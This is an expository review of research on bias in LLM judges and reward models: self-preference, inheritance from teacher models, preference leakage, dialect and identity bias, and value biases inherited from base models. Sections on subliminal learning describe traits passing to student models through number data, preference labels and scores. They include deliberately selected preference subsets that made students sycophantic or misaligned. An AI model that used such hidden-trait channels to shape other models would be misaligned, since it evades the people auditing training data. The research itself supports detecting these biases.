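Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 points of that were beyond what uncertainty explained. This excess was about zero for Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters and rose to 11.9 points at 32 billion, so a teacher as large as GPT-4 could still have a real self-preference.

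Later work also finds that some self-preference remains. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the effect shrank in some cases when the comparison models were of similar quality, but never disappeared. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, though the size depended on the measure. One GPT judge, Terra, had the most negative bias of any judge when it scored its own answers, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

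The control used by Roytburg and colleagues would also work for OffsetBias. If a third model wrote equally polished bad answers and the judge taught by GPT-4 wrongly preferred them as often as it did GPT-4's, the judge's bias would be toward polish.

### AGDe-Judge

Liu and colleagues' remedy, AGDe-Judge, brings in a second annotator, which they call the assistant model. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B in this role, with GPT-4 as the teacher. The procedure runs as follows:

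1. The assistant labels the same pairs as the teacher and writes its own feedback.
2. The developer takes pairs on which the two agree and uses them to train a separate scoring model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method adjusts a language model so that chosen answers become more probable than rejected ones, relative to where the model started.
3. The scoring model gives every pair a reward margin, and the developer discards pairs whose margin is below a threshold.
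4. For the remaining pairs, the assistant lists serious flaws in both answers, then rewrites the teacher's feedback around those flaws.
5. The developer fine-tunes the judge on the filtered labels and rewritten feedback.

If M is the probability that the trained scoring model gives an answer and M₀ is the probability before training, the margin is

t = ln[M(chosen) / M₀(chosen)] − ln[M(rejected) / M₀(rejected)].

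The team's best threshold for the margin was 5. A pair passes if training has multiplied the probability of the chosen answer by at least e⁵ (about 148) times the factor for the rejected one. When the teacher has ranked the worse of its own answers first, the margin should be small or negative, so the pair drops out. But the scoring model learned from pairs on which both annotators agreed, so it can't be expected to catch a preference they share, such as one for longer answers.

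With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 0.182 to 0.391. On the MT-Bench pairs, the judge's rate of picking GPT-4 fell from 75.3% to 68.7%, closer to the human rate of 62.8%. Training on a simple mix of the two annotators' data gave an accuracy of only 0.194 on OffsetBias, so adding a second annotator helped little unless it was used to filter and rewrite the data. The judge showed no sign of a new bias toward the assistant, since it preferred GPT-3.5's answers 66.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for people.

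Filtering the labels alone gave an accuracy of 0.274, and rewriting the feedback alone gave 0.335. The first figure is better evidence that bias passes through the labels than the shrinking gap is, and the second suggests that the feedback does more harm than the labels. When the assistant rephrased the feedback on the filtered pairs without looking for flaws, accuracy rose from 0.274 to 0.320. This gain may help explain how the feedback does harm. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists familiarity, the tendency of models to favour text they find predictable, among the contested explanations of self-preference. A judge trained to write like GPT-4 would find GPT-4's answers more predictable, whatever reasons the feedback gave. Nobody has tested this explanation on these judges.

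The repaired judge's score of 0.391 is still below chance. Given a good answer and a deliberately bad one written by GPT-4, the judge picks the bad one about 61% of the time. The score is also sensitive to the filter's threshold. A threshold of 5 gave 0.391, but 0 gave 0.277 and 10 gave 0.239, both lower than the 0.335 from rewriting without a filter. If the team chose 5 after seeing these scores, 0.391 is probably optimistic.

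Using Qwen as the only teacher, with no GPT-4 labels or feedback, is much simpler and does nearly as well on this test. The judge trained this way scored 0.360, and AGDe-Judge with Qwen as its assistant scored 0.373. However, AGDe-Judge's longer procedure preserves some of the benefit of a strong teacher. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, AGDe-Judge agreed with the human votes 60.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the judge taught by Qwen alone.

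### Preference leakage

In teacher preference bias, the teacher trained the judge. In preference leakage, the judge is related to the model that wrote a *competitor's* training data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on answers from GPT-4o and then has GPT-4o rank it against rivals. The chatbot has picked up GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o may reward it for that. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the judge and the data-writing model can be related:

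- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against one another on two standard question sets.

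The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o is a fifth above it, for an excess of 20%. The score averages this excess over the two students. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, which in an even contest would mean win rates of about 62% and 38%. Changing the relationship between judge and data-writer gave these scores:

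| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the trained student wrote the data for a fresh student, so the style survived an extra generation with little loss.

The score for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), and every large score in the main experiment involves Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so neither favors its own student more than the other does. The score compares judges with each other and not with people, so it can show that two judges favor their own students but not which of them is less accurate.

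Much of the leakage seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the content. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, this lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small BERT classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. So the answers contain traces of the student that wrote them, but asking a judge whether it recognises the author won't reveal them.

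The team also tested judges on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. Their measure of lopsided errors started at 17.8. Telling the judge about the problem did not help (18.3), but correcting its scores with a separate calibration set lowered the measure to 7.3.

Preference leakage can also affect small judges. A judge trained on GPT-4's feedback inherits GPT-4's preferences, so it would probably favour both GPT-4 and chatbots trained on GPT-4's answers.

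The leakage score was 23.6% for students that imitated the large models' whole answers, but 5.2% for students trained by DPO on the large models' choices between pairs of the students' own answers. Such preference labels transmit much less than whole texts, and experiments in 2026 tested how much they can transmit when the texts contain nothing relevant.

### Traits hidden in labels

These experiments build on a phenomenon called subliminal learning, which *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and reproduces. A teacher model is told that it loves cats, then writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers starts to name the cat as its favourite animal, although no cat appears in its training data.

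Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, removed the teacher's writing from this setup. An unbiased student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model acted as judge. For each list, the researchers calculated

Δs = ln P(list | "you love cats") − ln P(list | neutral instruction),

where P is the probability the judge gives the list under each instruction. The list with the highest Δs became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The student then trained on these pairs by DPO. A control student trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so any difference between the two had to come from the direction of the labels.

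The researchers asked both students for their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The normally trained student gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped student did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas the figure was 52%, about what chance would produce.

Developers would not normally use a judge like this one. It never gives a verdict, and subtracting the neutral probability removes almost everything except the trait. When the researchers instead asked the judge which of two lists it preferred, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The swapped student showed a stronger preference for the animal, so the labels had an effect, but in the wrong direction. A judge fine-tuned to have the trait did better on lions and pandas but failed on cats. The experiment therefore does not show that judges that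 answer in text reliably transmit a trait.

### Traits hidden in scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a more ordinary training method, the group-based reinforcement learning that developers also use for generative judges. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words. Each list's score was the probability assigned to it by a judge with a favourite animal, without subtracting a neutral judge's probability. The researchers paired each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal, and measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart.

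The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two of which failed a validity check before training. Seventeen of the other 46 showed transmission at a 5% false-discovery rate, all in the judge's direction. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the twin runs, and the largest by about 18%. The animal that students named in sampled answers shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested, and neither result is secure given the number of tests.

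The evidence that the scores caused the transmission is stronger. In two combinations, the researchers split the reward into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. Training on the shared part alone moved the student just as far from its starting point but removed the transmission.

Simple patterns carried the signal. Judges favoured invented words with letters from their animal's name, and each animal's name shifted the judge toward larger or smaller numbers. Much of the number pattern remained when the judge was told that it *hated* the animal. Of the six combinations tested, love for the animal passed to the student in five, hatred in three and a neutral mention in two. Much of the signal therefore comes from the animal's name being in the judge's instructions, rather than from the judge's preference.

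Kim and Choi then made the judge favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again with students that wrote only meaningless strings. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed an effect on how the student described its own manner, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. In the clearest case, a Qwen student came to describe itself as harsher. Choices between answers moved by at most about one percentage point.

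### Which judges are exposed

None of these experiments trained a judge. The students answered questions about animals or about themselves, so it is unknown whether a hidden trait would change how they judge other models' answers. It could, because a model trained by DPO can also score answers, which is how AGDe-Judge gets its reward margins.

Whether a judge picks up this kind of signal from its teacher depends largely on whether the two share a base model. Kim and Choi found no reliable transmission when the judge came from another model family, or with eight-billion-parameter models of either family. A small Mistral judge taught by GPT-4 should therefore be fairly safe. Researchers disagree about how general the rule is. Feng and colleagues report weak transmission between different base models through training data made of numbers. They also review work in which a trait passed between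 models through ordinary answers, possibly because those answers still contained faint traces of the trait that a careful reader could find.

Real preference data can also pass on a model's bias. In logit-linear selection, a model scores existing pairs by how much an instruction such as "be sycophantic" would raise its preference for the chosen answer, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used this method to select subsets of a public preference collection. Students trained on these subsets showed sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, including students from different model families than the scoring model. The selection here is deliberate, but the large preference collections also use models to decide which pairs to keep.

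The usual way of training small judges may increase the risk that they inherit a teacher's biases. Developers often train a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that permits only a few directions of change, instead of changing all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model biased toward cats. The student with the smallest adapter then named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Low-rank adapters also transmitted traits more strongly than full fine-tuning when the training data were selected preference pairs. Liu and colleagues trained their judges with low-rank adapters.

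### Why a reader would miss it

A hidden trait is harder to detect than a length bias, which can be checked by counting words in the chosen and rejected answers. Each text is harmless, and no label looks wrong, because one list of random numbers is as good as another. The trait appears as a slight tendency across thousands of pairs, and it may be visible only in the probabilities that a particular model gives the texts. A judge's average scores also reveal little. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the trait accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect on the scores, and the rest was common to both judges.

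Hu and colleagues show that the search is hard even for a language model. They gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from number data with a hidden favourite animal and had it propose, over many rounds, an instruction that might have produced them. It never named the animal in 20 attempts, and one of its best guesses was an instruction to solve number puzzles. Their method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. SALVE first learns a string of numerical vectors that, used in place of an instruction, makes the data as probable as possible. It then has the model describe those vectors in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. SALVE also recovered descriptions of the traits in the selected preference pairs, but Hu and colleagues had built each of those sets around a single trait, and an ordinary preference collection may contain many weaker ones.

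## Bias against dialects and social groups

Group bias extends identity bias to include dialect. A judge has it if its verdicts change systematically with cues to someone's social identity while the content stays the same. The person may be the user, the apparent author of an answer, or someone the text is about, and the cue may be a statement, a word in the question, or the writer's dialect. Reactions to race, gender and dialect are easier to test than hidden traits because a researcher can change the cue and leave everything else alone.

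The right test depends on where the cue is. If it is in an answer, both versions of that answer should get the same score. If it is in the prompt, equal scores are too much to ask. Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores under different prompts share no common scale, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out. Suppose a reward model gives two answers 3.0 and 2.0 when the prompt mentions a man, and 2.6 and 1.6 when it mentions a woman. Both scores fall, but the same answer wins by the same margin. The judge has a group bias only if the margin changes, that is, if

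[r(x, a) − r(x, b)] − [r(x′, a) − r(x′, b)]

differs systematically from zero, where x and x′ are the two versions of the prompt and a and b are the answers.

Some fairness tests compare a reward model's scores across different prompts. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, call a reward model fair if its average score is the same for every group, even when the groups ask different questions. They used eight academic fields as their groups and had eight reward models score expert-written abstracts from each field. Every model scored some fields higher than others. But each abstract answers a different prompt, so these gaps may be arbitrary offsets that would never change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

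### When the cue should matter

Sometimes the right answer depends on a person's identity. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that bans headwear and interviews someone wearing either a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse the cap but not the hijab. A judge model that ignored this difference would get the case wrong. Yet the paper reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences.

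Demir and colleagues deal with this by sorting pairs of prompts according to whether the answers should differ. They built 2,582 pairs in which the prompts differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the two people should get the same answer. In 379 pairs, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, the answers have to differ. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either a tailored or a neutral answer is acceptable. A language model sorted the pairs under a policy that the team wrote with domain experts, and they acknowledge that some of the choices are contestable.

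A judge's preference for one dialect over another is not always a bias. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. If a user asks a chatbot in AAL, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the chatbot should refuse, just as it should if the question were in standard English. It is less clear whether the refusal should be in AAL. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. So a judge that prefers a refusal written in standard English isn't necessarily biased against AAL speakers, but it is biased against them if it prefers refusing over answering only when the question is in standard English.

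### Seventeen reward models and two dialects

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on paired texts in AAL and White Mainstream English, their term for what is usually called standard American English. They took the test pairs from RewardBench, removed those containing code, and used rules to translate the remaining 1,843 prompts and their answers into AAL. One set of rules changes grammar, for example by dropping "is", and another changes spelling to reflect pronunciation.

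All 17 models matched the original labels less often on the AAL versions. Agreement fell by an average of 4 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model preferred the refusal in standard English but preferred the other answer, "1234", in AAL.

That example also shows a problem with the method. The translated refusal says that the PIN should "only be known to deh owner of deh device", while "1234" contains no words to translate, so the model may have been reacting to the odd spelling of one answer. In earlier work, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. None of the experiments includes a control with ordinary misspellings, so some of the 4-point loss may be an effect of unfamiliar spelling in general.

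The team also tested which dialect the models score higher in replies. On the machine-translated texts, all 17 models gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in AAL. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in AAL with rewrites in standard English. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no reliable difference. This test is also imperfect, because tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers and the models scored them without a prompt. But it does show that the consistently higher scores for standard English across all 17 models depend on machine-translated text.

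### Too little dialect, or labels against it

The training data for 13 of the 17 models are public. Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 texts from each dataset and ran them through a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL. The datasets' average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. AAL is therefore rare in the preference data, which the team suggests may partly explain the loss of accuracy.

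Having little African American Language (AAL) in the preference data is a different problem from bias in the labels, such as the bias towards lists. When AAL is rare, the labels can't be biased much against it, but the judge may be worse at reading it. The judge then has a group bias, because its verdicts change with the dialect, but it didn't inherit that bias from the labels. Rebalancing the existing labels would do little to reduce it, though adding pairs written in AAL might help. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same judge with and without such pairs.

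The classifier results also give reason to doubt that the translated texts represent AAL well. The classifier scored them only 0.10 to 0.15, not far above the 0.06 to 0.12 it gave the originals. Either it misses many features of AAL, or the translations contain few of them.

### A preference that changes with the task

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in reward models than the steady penalty on AAL that *Rejected Dialects* might suggest. The study used 1,200 reasoning problems, each in a standard version and an AAL version. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after each version of a problem, so only the dialect of the question varied.

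Eight of the ten models gave reliably different scores to the two versions. Five scored the answer higher after the standard question and three after the AAL question. The direction also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, while the AAL version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. The difference on mathematics was too small to distinguish from zero. All these effects are small compared with the spread of the scores.

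The study also tested whether the models score the dialect's vocabulary lower. Elle collected word-pieces that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models then scored each one as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The dialect pieces scored higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. This does not show that the models favor AAL, because the two sets of words also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question. But it is evidence against the idea that the models mark down dialect words wherever they occur.

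As with the scores for abstracts, a difference of 0.43 on the reasoning problems may be an offset shared by every answer to the same prompt. The experiment shows that reward models' scores depend on the dialect of the question, but testing whether dialect changes which answer scores higher would require at least two answers to each problem.

The best-supported claim is that reward models agree with the labels somewhat less often when a rule-based translation puts the whole exchange into AAL. They do not penalize AAL uniformly, since their preference between the dialects varies with the text, the task and the model. Adding a fixed bonus for AAL answers as a correction would therefore make some models' verdicts worse.

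### "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used a blunter cue. They put a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", at the start of an answer. Their reward models read both answers together, in both orders, and the answer with the better result wins. The team defined two measures:

- **Auto-influence** is the effect of the prefix when the answers are the same. The judge compares an answer that begins "I am a woman" with the same answer beginning "I am a man". An unbiased judge would pick each half the time, and the measure is the distance from 50%.
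- **Cross-influence** is the effect on accuracy when the answers differ. One prefix goes on the better answer and another on the worse one, and the measure is the change from the judge's accuracy without prefixes.

A judge can have high auto-influence and low cross-influence if it uses the prefix only to break ties.

One of the team's judges was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on votes from Reddit's legal advice forum. Given the same answer twice, it picked "I am a woman" over "I am a man" 90.5% of the time, and over no prefix 98.8% of the time. The comparison between the two prefixes is the more informative, because a judge might favour any personal statement over none. The prefixes also overrode quality in some pairs. Without them, the judge was right 79% of the time, and its accuracy changed as follows:

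| Prefix on better answer | Prefix on worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Woman | −18.0 |
| Man | Woman | −9.2 |
| Woman | Man | +5.8 |
| Woman | None | +9.0 |

On a human resources forum, adding "I am a man" to the better answer and "I am a woman" to the worse one lowered the same base model's accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

To find the source of the bias, Kumar and colleagues trained judges from seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. They used data from four Reddit forums in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and Anthropic's preference data on helpful and harmless answers. The direction of the bias depended mostly on the dataset. Judges trained on Reddit votes favoured the prefix "I am a woman" over "I am a man", and usually "I am black" over "I am white". Judges trained on Anthropic's data generally preferred no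 prefix to a statement of gender. The answers in that data come from a machine, so any statement of identity would look out of place in them. These judges also tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black".

Before training, preferences differed between base models. When asked which answer was better, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became similar, but the base model still affected the strength of the bias. On the legal advice data, the average gender effect ranged from 36 to 48 points, out of a maximum of 50.

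This is better evidence of inheritance than either dialect study, because the same base models acquired different preferences from different data. But the team did not identify the pattern in the Reddit votes that favours women's answers, or show that voters preferred those answers. The judge may have learned that comments from personal experience do well, although this would not explain why it prefers a woman's experience to a man's.

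### Random prefixes as a remedy

To counter this bias, Kumar and colleagues added counterfactual examples to the training data. They made three extra copies of every pair, put a randomly chosen prefix on each answer in the copies, and kept the original label. In these copies, a prefix is as likely to appear on the better answer as on the worse one, so it does not help the judge predict the label.

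They tried this with the Llama 2 model. Cross-influence fell substantially, the judge showed almost no preference between different identities, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. However, it still preferred answers with no prefix. The team thinks it had learned to recognise irrelevant text, but it isn't obvious why random assignment would teach it to do that, so the explanation remains open.

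Some of the benefit carried over to other identities. Training with race prefixes reduced the effect of gender prefixes on accuracy, though less than training with gender prefixes did. But both kinds of prefix are short sentences beginning with "I am", so the judge may have learned to ignore sentences of that form. The experiment does not test whether the judge would also ignore a name, a passing mention of a husband, or a dialect.

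### The same answer for a different person

Demir and colleagues studied cues about race and gender in the question, which are more realistic than an answer that states its author's race. They tested an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the second Skywork series on answers that mention neither race nor gender. The model scored each answer with two prompts that differed in the race or gender of the person mentioned. Scores averaged 0.243 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.236 higher when it mentioned a man rather than a woman.

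Most of that difference doesn't affect the verdict, because it applies to every answer to the prompt, but the rest depends on which version of the prompt the answer was written for. Answers a model wrote for the white version gained 0.331 when the reward model scored them with that version instead of the Black one, while answers written for the Black version gained only 0.153. If one answer of each kind competes, changing the person in the prompt from Black to white moves the margin by 0.178 in favour of the answer written for the white version. For gender, the shift is 0.291. These shifts would only change the winner in fairly close contests, but they reward a model in training for writing differently for different people.

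The constant part favours white people and men, while the judges trained on Reddit votes favoured answers from people who called themselves Black or female. Both results can be true because the cue describes the person in the question in the first case and the answer's author in the second. A developer therefore can't know which group a judge will favour without testing it.

### From the judge to the people who use AI

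A judge that is biased against a group can pass that bias on to the models it helps train, and can remove the group's language from the training data it filters.

To measure the effect of training, Demir and colleagues took a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mention no people and trained it further by reinforcement learning, using scores from a Skywork reward model. All the training prompts came from the class where race and gender should make no difference. The model's answers earned higher rewards on other prompts too, but the gap between groups widened on a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Its open-ended answers also got worse on all four of the team's measures: consistent substance, consistent tone, equal assumptions about a person's abilities, and no unprompted remarks about identity. Three language models scored the open-ended answers,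 so those results may reflect the judges' own biases.

There is good reason to think the reward signal caused the differences between groups. Before this training, answers written for the two groups scored about the same when the researchers swapped the identity words and scored both with the same prompt. Afterwards, the reward model preferred the answers written for the group in the prompt. Adding a penalty for that gap to the reward made the differences between groups grow more slowly, but no version the researchers tried prevented the growth. The experiment did not examine the preference labels, so it can't show whether the reward model inherited its bias from annotators.

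Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical support for the link from judge to trained model. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, they prove that, under their assumptions, fairness in a reward model carries over to a model trained on its scores. But their definition of fairness only requires the judge to give the annotators' choices similar probabilities across groups, so a judge could meet it and still change its verdicts when the identity cue changes. The proof also doesn't imply that every unfair judge produces an unfair model.

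Neither dialect study trained a chatbot, so the effect of dialect bias on training can only be inferred. If a reward model scores standard English higher, reinforcement learning should push a chatbot towards it, even with users who write in AAL. But results on human-written texts were mixed, so the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain.

The effect of filtering is also inferred. Suppose 5% of the texts in a collection are in AAL and are as good as the rest, but the judge scores them half a standard deviation lower on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, a cutoff that keeps 10% of the standard-English texts keeps only 3.7% of the AAL texts, and the share of AAL falls from 5% to 1.9%. A judge trained on the remaining texts would have even less AAL to learn from and might become less accurate on it. None of these studies has measured this feedback loop in a real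 training collection.

Even if a judge stopped reacting to cues, it could still apply one group's standards over another's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares the judgments of 23 language models with those of different groups of annotators on subjective tasks, including rating offensiveness. Without any information about the annotators, the models came closest to white, college-educated people. Giving the models a demographic profile to adopt moved their judgments towards majority groups but away from the minority groups it was supposed to help. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys and found that they agreed most with people from the South with less formal education. The two studies used different models and questions, so there may be no single group whose views judges generally share.

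Harm to users has been measured least directly. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAL speakers describe frustration with speech recognition and chatbots, and the effort of switching to standard English to get better results. These interviews are evidence of harm from whole systems, and a biased judge may be only one of several causes.

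## What comes from the base model or the prompt instead

A judge can be biased before it is trained on any preference labels. Before this training, Mistral-7B favoured GPT-4's bad answers, and Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic". Cleaning the labels may not remove such a bias.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models on truthfulness datasets after removing the explicitly political content found in them. The models still usually scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and the gap usually grew with model size. The paper did not identify a cause in the data. One possible cause is a left-leaning bias in the base models.

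### Crossing base models with datasets

A researcher can separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data by training two base models on each of two datasets, which gives four judges. Suppose base model A picks lists in 80% of counterfactual pairs after training on the first dataset and 60% after the second, while base model B picks them in 75% and 55%. Changing the dataset moves that rate by 20 points with either base model, and changing the base model moves it by 5, so most of the difference between the judges comes from the data. If changing the base model moved the rate more, most of the difference would come from the base model.

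*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applied this design to chat models. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, T5 and OLMo, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and by fine-tuning data 0.028. Both groupings are loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

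The team also repeated each run with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the training examples. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so comparing only one judge per dataset can mislead. The study is only indirect evidence about judges, because it fine-tuned models on example answers without preference labels.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) trained two chat models, Qwen and Llama, on each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The researchers asked the models what to say in awkward situations, such as when someone has baked a cake that deserves one star, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. UltraFeedback pushed both models towards informativeness, while Anthropic's data pushed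 both towards kindness. With either dataset, though, Qwen gave more weight to informativeness than Llama did. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

For judges themselves, the best experiment that varies both the base model and the preference data concerns self-preference. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, trained reward models from Tulu, Llama and Qwen models on two collections: Skywork, and 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labelled for the Tulu project. The reward models then scored answers from eight chatbots to 977 prompts. Because some chatbots write better answers than others, the paper compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, even when all were trained on the same collection. The data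 also had an effect. Training on the Tulu collection, which includes answers from a Tulu model, made reward models favour Tulu's answers more than training on Skywork did.

A judge's base model may bias its verdicts toward familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that prompted judges preferred text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A reward model starts from a network that learned to predict text, so it may keep some of this preference.

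### "Freedom" and "love"

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this in ten public reward models. The researchers had each model score every word-piece in its vocabulary (at least 128,000) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Common words scored higher than rare ones in most of the models. The effect remained in five of the ten after the researchers allowed for positive words being more common.

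Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "freedom". Across all ten models, however, the effect of the base model was hard to separate from general quality, because the Gemma-based models included the three highest on the RewardBench leaderboard. Once the analysis included leaderboard rank, the base model explained little more.

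*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference more carefully on ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. The models ranked words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated for two broad kinds of value, agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love").

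On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual values) was 0.40 to 0.43. If the values follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.4 means a random value from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

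The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. This is a useful control because a model that simply scored words like "freedom" highly would also rank them high when asked for the worst thing ever. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words of authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words of care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference on care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect the words themselves rather than the values.

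The difference between the two families is also one of degree, because both averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring word-pieces. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Because the public reward models differ in training data and method as well as in base model, Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the models that developers start from. They calculated how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to reply with each of 82 nouns from the dictionary. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this again reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, showed the same pattern.

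The researchers also treated the gap between the two models as a reward model in its own right. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In theory, training with a reward r then turns a model that gives a word probability p into one that gives it a probability q proportional to p·e^(βr), where β sets the strength of the training. Solving for r gives

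r = (1/β) ln(q / p) + constant.

With p from Gemma and q from Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is dominated by scraps of text that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · ln(q / p).

If Llama answers "Freedom" with probability 0.6 and Gemma with 0.2, the score is 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44. A code fragment with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁴ has a far larger ratio, but its score is almost zero.

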